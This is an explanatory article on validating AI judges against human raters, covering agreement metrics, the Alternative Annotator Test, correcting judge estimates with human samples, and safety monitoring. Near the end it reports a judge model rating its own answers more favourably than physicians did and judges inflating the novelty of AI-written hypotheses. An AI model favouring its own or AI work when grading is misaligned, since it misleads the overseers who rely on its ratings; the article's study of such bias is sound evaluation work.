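Teams usually validate an AI judge by comparing how often it agrees with human raters with how often the raters agree with one another. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a judge of financial models matched the experts' consensus in 87% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 89%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports almost identical figures for judging whether an AI response broke a rule.

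An AI judge can agree with human raters often and still miss the cases that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could check pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. On the English set, a panel of AI models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did. But the AI panel flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, while 5.5% were faulty. Because most pairs were fine, approving nearly all of them was enough to produce high agreement.

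Correlation can mislead too. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated with people's scores better than people's scores did with one another. But the judge rated the best models too highly and the worst too harshly. Exaggerating these differences strengthened the correlation but made the scores less accurate.

Agreement among several AI judges is even weaker evidence, because they may all make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did about how comprehensive some legal reasoning was, but the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). This may be partly because the annotators themselves barely agreed on this question.

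### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team still has to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It compares the judge with each human rater to find out which better represents the rest of the group:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
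2. The team sets one person aside. For each item, it checks how well that person's label and the judge's label match everyone else's.
3. It calculates the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. It tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
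5. It repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than one expert on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge's share is 80% and the expert's is 85%. With the allowance for experts and a standard error of 0.059, the test statistic is:

t = (0.85 − 0.80 − 0.20) / 0.059 ≈ −2.5

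This result is statistically significant, so the judge "beats" an expert who did better on more items. With the smaller allowance for crowd workers, t would be only −0.8 and the judge wouldn't win. A larger allowance for experts makes sense financially, but it is risky in medicine or safety testing, where teams hire experts because mistakes are serious. Those teams should choose a smaller allowance.

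Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With basic instructions, all six passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries. Adding four labelled examples to the instructions helped nearly all the models they tried it on, and two of them then passed when rating summaries.

The results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, all the models passed when judging sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine criteria. A team should therefore test each criterion separately.

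The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It randomly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if, after many draws, it is unlikely that the replacement increases disagreement by more than 10%.

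Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each model could use its best set of instructions. The higher figure somewhat overstates the judges' performance, because trying several versions gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Every judge passed for restaurant reviews, but none did for hate speech, persuasion or loneliness. The people who labelled loneliness agreed very closely, so a vague question doesn't explain the judges' failure there.

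One image dataset had known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, although labelling images is simpler than judging advice. Omar and colleagues also warn against using the test when people barely agree with each other, because even a judge that answers at random can then pass.

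### Which people the judge agrees with

Narayanan argued in November 2026 that agreement describes a judge and a particular group of people together, so it can't be a property of the judge alone. The evidence comes from 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated separately. Averaged over four criteria, the correlations were:

| Whose ratings | With the experts | With the crowd workers |
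|---|---|---|
| The AI judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the group, compared with the rest | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The judge would seem fairly good to a developer who had only the expert ratings and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings. A better judge wouldn't have solved this. As Narayanan moved from the smallest model to one 64 times larger, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

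The crowd workers agreed with one another quite well, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article being summarised and hardly at all with which system had written the summary, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between systems.

This result comes from a single dataset, and the two groups followed different procedures. The experts saw one another's scores before rating a second time, while the crowd workers rated only once, so Narayanan can't tell whether expertise or procedure caused the gap. Either way, anyone who reports a judge's agreement with human raters should say whose ratings they used, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) also recommends. The result of the Alternative Annotator Test also depends on who the raters are, so a judge that passes against crowd workers could fail against doctors.

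### Using a judge to stretch human ratings

A team can use an AI judge and human raters together. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates every item, people rate a random sample, and the team uses the human ratings to correct the judge's overall result.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. People re-rate a random 400, of which the judge had passed 80%, and they pass only 75%. The judge was 5 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the outputs is:

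82% − (80% − 75%) = 77%

The human ratings alone would give an estimate of 75%, with this margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 4.2 points

The margin for the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 11% of the 400. The difference between their verdicts is 1 or −1 on those outputs and 0 on the rest, with an average of 0.05, so its variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. Kim's formula adds the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all 10,000 outputs to a penalty for having them rate only 400:

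1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 10,000 + (1/400 − 1/10,000) × 0.1075) ≈ 3.3 points

Without the judge, people would have to rate more than 600 outputs to get a margin this small. But if the judge disagreed with them on more than about 19% of the sample, subtracting its error would give a wider margin than ignoring the judge. Kim's full method avoids this by first using the sample to estimate how well the judge's rating predicts a person's, so a useless judge has little effect on the result.

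The formula also helps a team plan how many human ratings to collect. Suppose the team wants the precision of 200 human ratings, and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings. With 2,000 AI ratings, it needs only 65 human ones. It will need at least 60 however many AI ratings it adds, because the judge's ratings don't explain the remaining 30%. If the judge is good at some criteria and bad at others, people should rate more outputs on the criteria it judges badly. In Kim's examples, this saves up to 13% of the human work.

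The sample that humans rate must be random, and the method assumes that their ratings are right. The method corrects an average, which is enough to estimate a failure rate, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked outputs the judge got wrong, so it doesn't help a user who received one of the bad answers.

### Where a judge can do most of the work

An AI judge can most easily replace human raters in filtering pre-training text, because no single page's score has to be right and the developer can test the whole selection by training a small model on it.

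An AI judge also suits repeated tests during development. A team might change its system's instructions ten times in a week, and having people rate 500 answers again after each change would be tedious. A judge that is too lenient can still usually identify the better version if it is equally lenient with the old and new ones. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version differs in a way that affects the judge's bias, such as by giving longer answers.

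In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret remarks from interviews with teachers. An AI judge scored all 3,560 interpretations, and trained evaluators rated 60. The judge's average score for each model broadly tracked the evaluators' average, but its scores for individual interpretations were often wrong when a remark's meaning was subtle or not literal. The researchers recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models and people to make the finer choices.

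People should also check what a good score means in practice. METR (2026) had maintainers of software projects review code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

### Where people must keep checking the judge

Safety ratings need more human work because the serious mistakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous and a judge misses 30 of them but makes no other mistakes, it is still right 99.7% of the time.

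Judges also remain less reliable on some safety questions. In *CAREBench*, even a weighted panel of leading models reached a kappa of only 0.55 with human annotators on risks to children. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so judge error doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

In monitoring, Kumar M and colleagues checked the judge at Lowe's against 12,980 records labelled by four annotators. It scored 0.93 out of 1 at sorting messages by topic. However, only one annotator labelled each record, so nobody knows how closely the annotators would have agreed with each other. Sorting messages by topic is also easier than judging whether an answer is true.

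A check like this goes out of date when the products, the chatbot or the judge changes. People should therefore rate a fresh random sample at regular intervals. Kim's method can turn those ratings into a corrected failure rate.

### Questions about people themselves

An AI judge could help grade the plans participants write in an uplift trial, but a simulated novice can't show whether a real novice would misread an instruction, contaminate a sample or give up.

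The same problem affects user experience. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on different headlines, then compared the predictions with thousands of real experiments. The predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect, so if a better headline raised clicks by 1 percentage point, they would typically have shown a rise of about 0.4 points. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and newer ones may do better, but a company would need to compare their predictions with real users' behaviour to find out.

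### When the judge may know more than the expert

These ways of validating a judge mostly treat human ratings as the standard. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues that human ratings can't remain an unquestioned gold standard if models match or surpass people. An expert who can't follow a model's proof, or has only two minutes to check a long answer, may be less reliable than the AI judge.

Norman and colleagues found that on a test with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, chose correctly 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, did so 96% of the time. The newer model's lead shrank to two points on a test that used human preferences as the standard, where GPT-4o scored 83% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85%.

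A judge that is weaker than the model it grades can also distort the result. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compared two AI judges on difficult mathematics problems. In the disagreements that people audited, the weaker judge was wrong 96% of the time. A human grader who lacks the expertise to judge the answers could cause the same problem.

The Alternative Annotator Test can't detect a judge that is better than the whole group of human raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score, so a judge that correctly overruled a mistaken majority would score lower.

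Still, when an AI judge disagrees with experts, the experts may be right. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians and three AI judges compared the same medical answers. They generally agreed on the best of four systems but not on the order of the others. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last, while GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favourably. The physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison and may have missed some merits of GPT-5.5's shorter answers, but self-preference is at least as likely an explanation.

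AI judges also seem to overrate AI's ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated judges' scores with 25,139 expert ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a gap that the experts' ratings didn't support.

When an AI judge and an expert disagree, teams can sometimes run the code, check the cited source or find out what happened to the patient, and score both against the result. If models keep proving more accurate than experts, they should take over much of the rating that experts now do. But even if a more capable model can predict how people would answer whether a reply feels cruel, or how much risk the public should accept, it doesn't have the authority to replace their answers.
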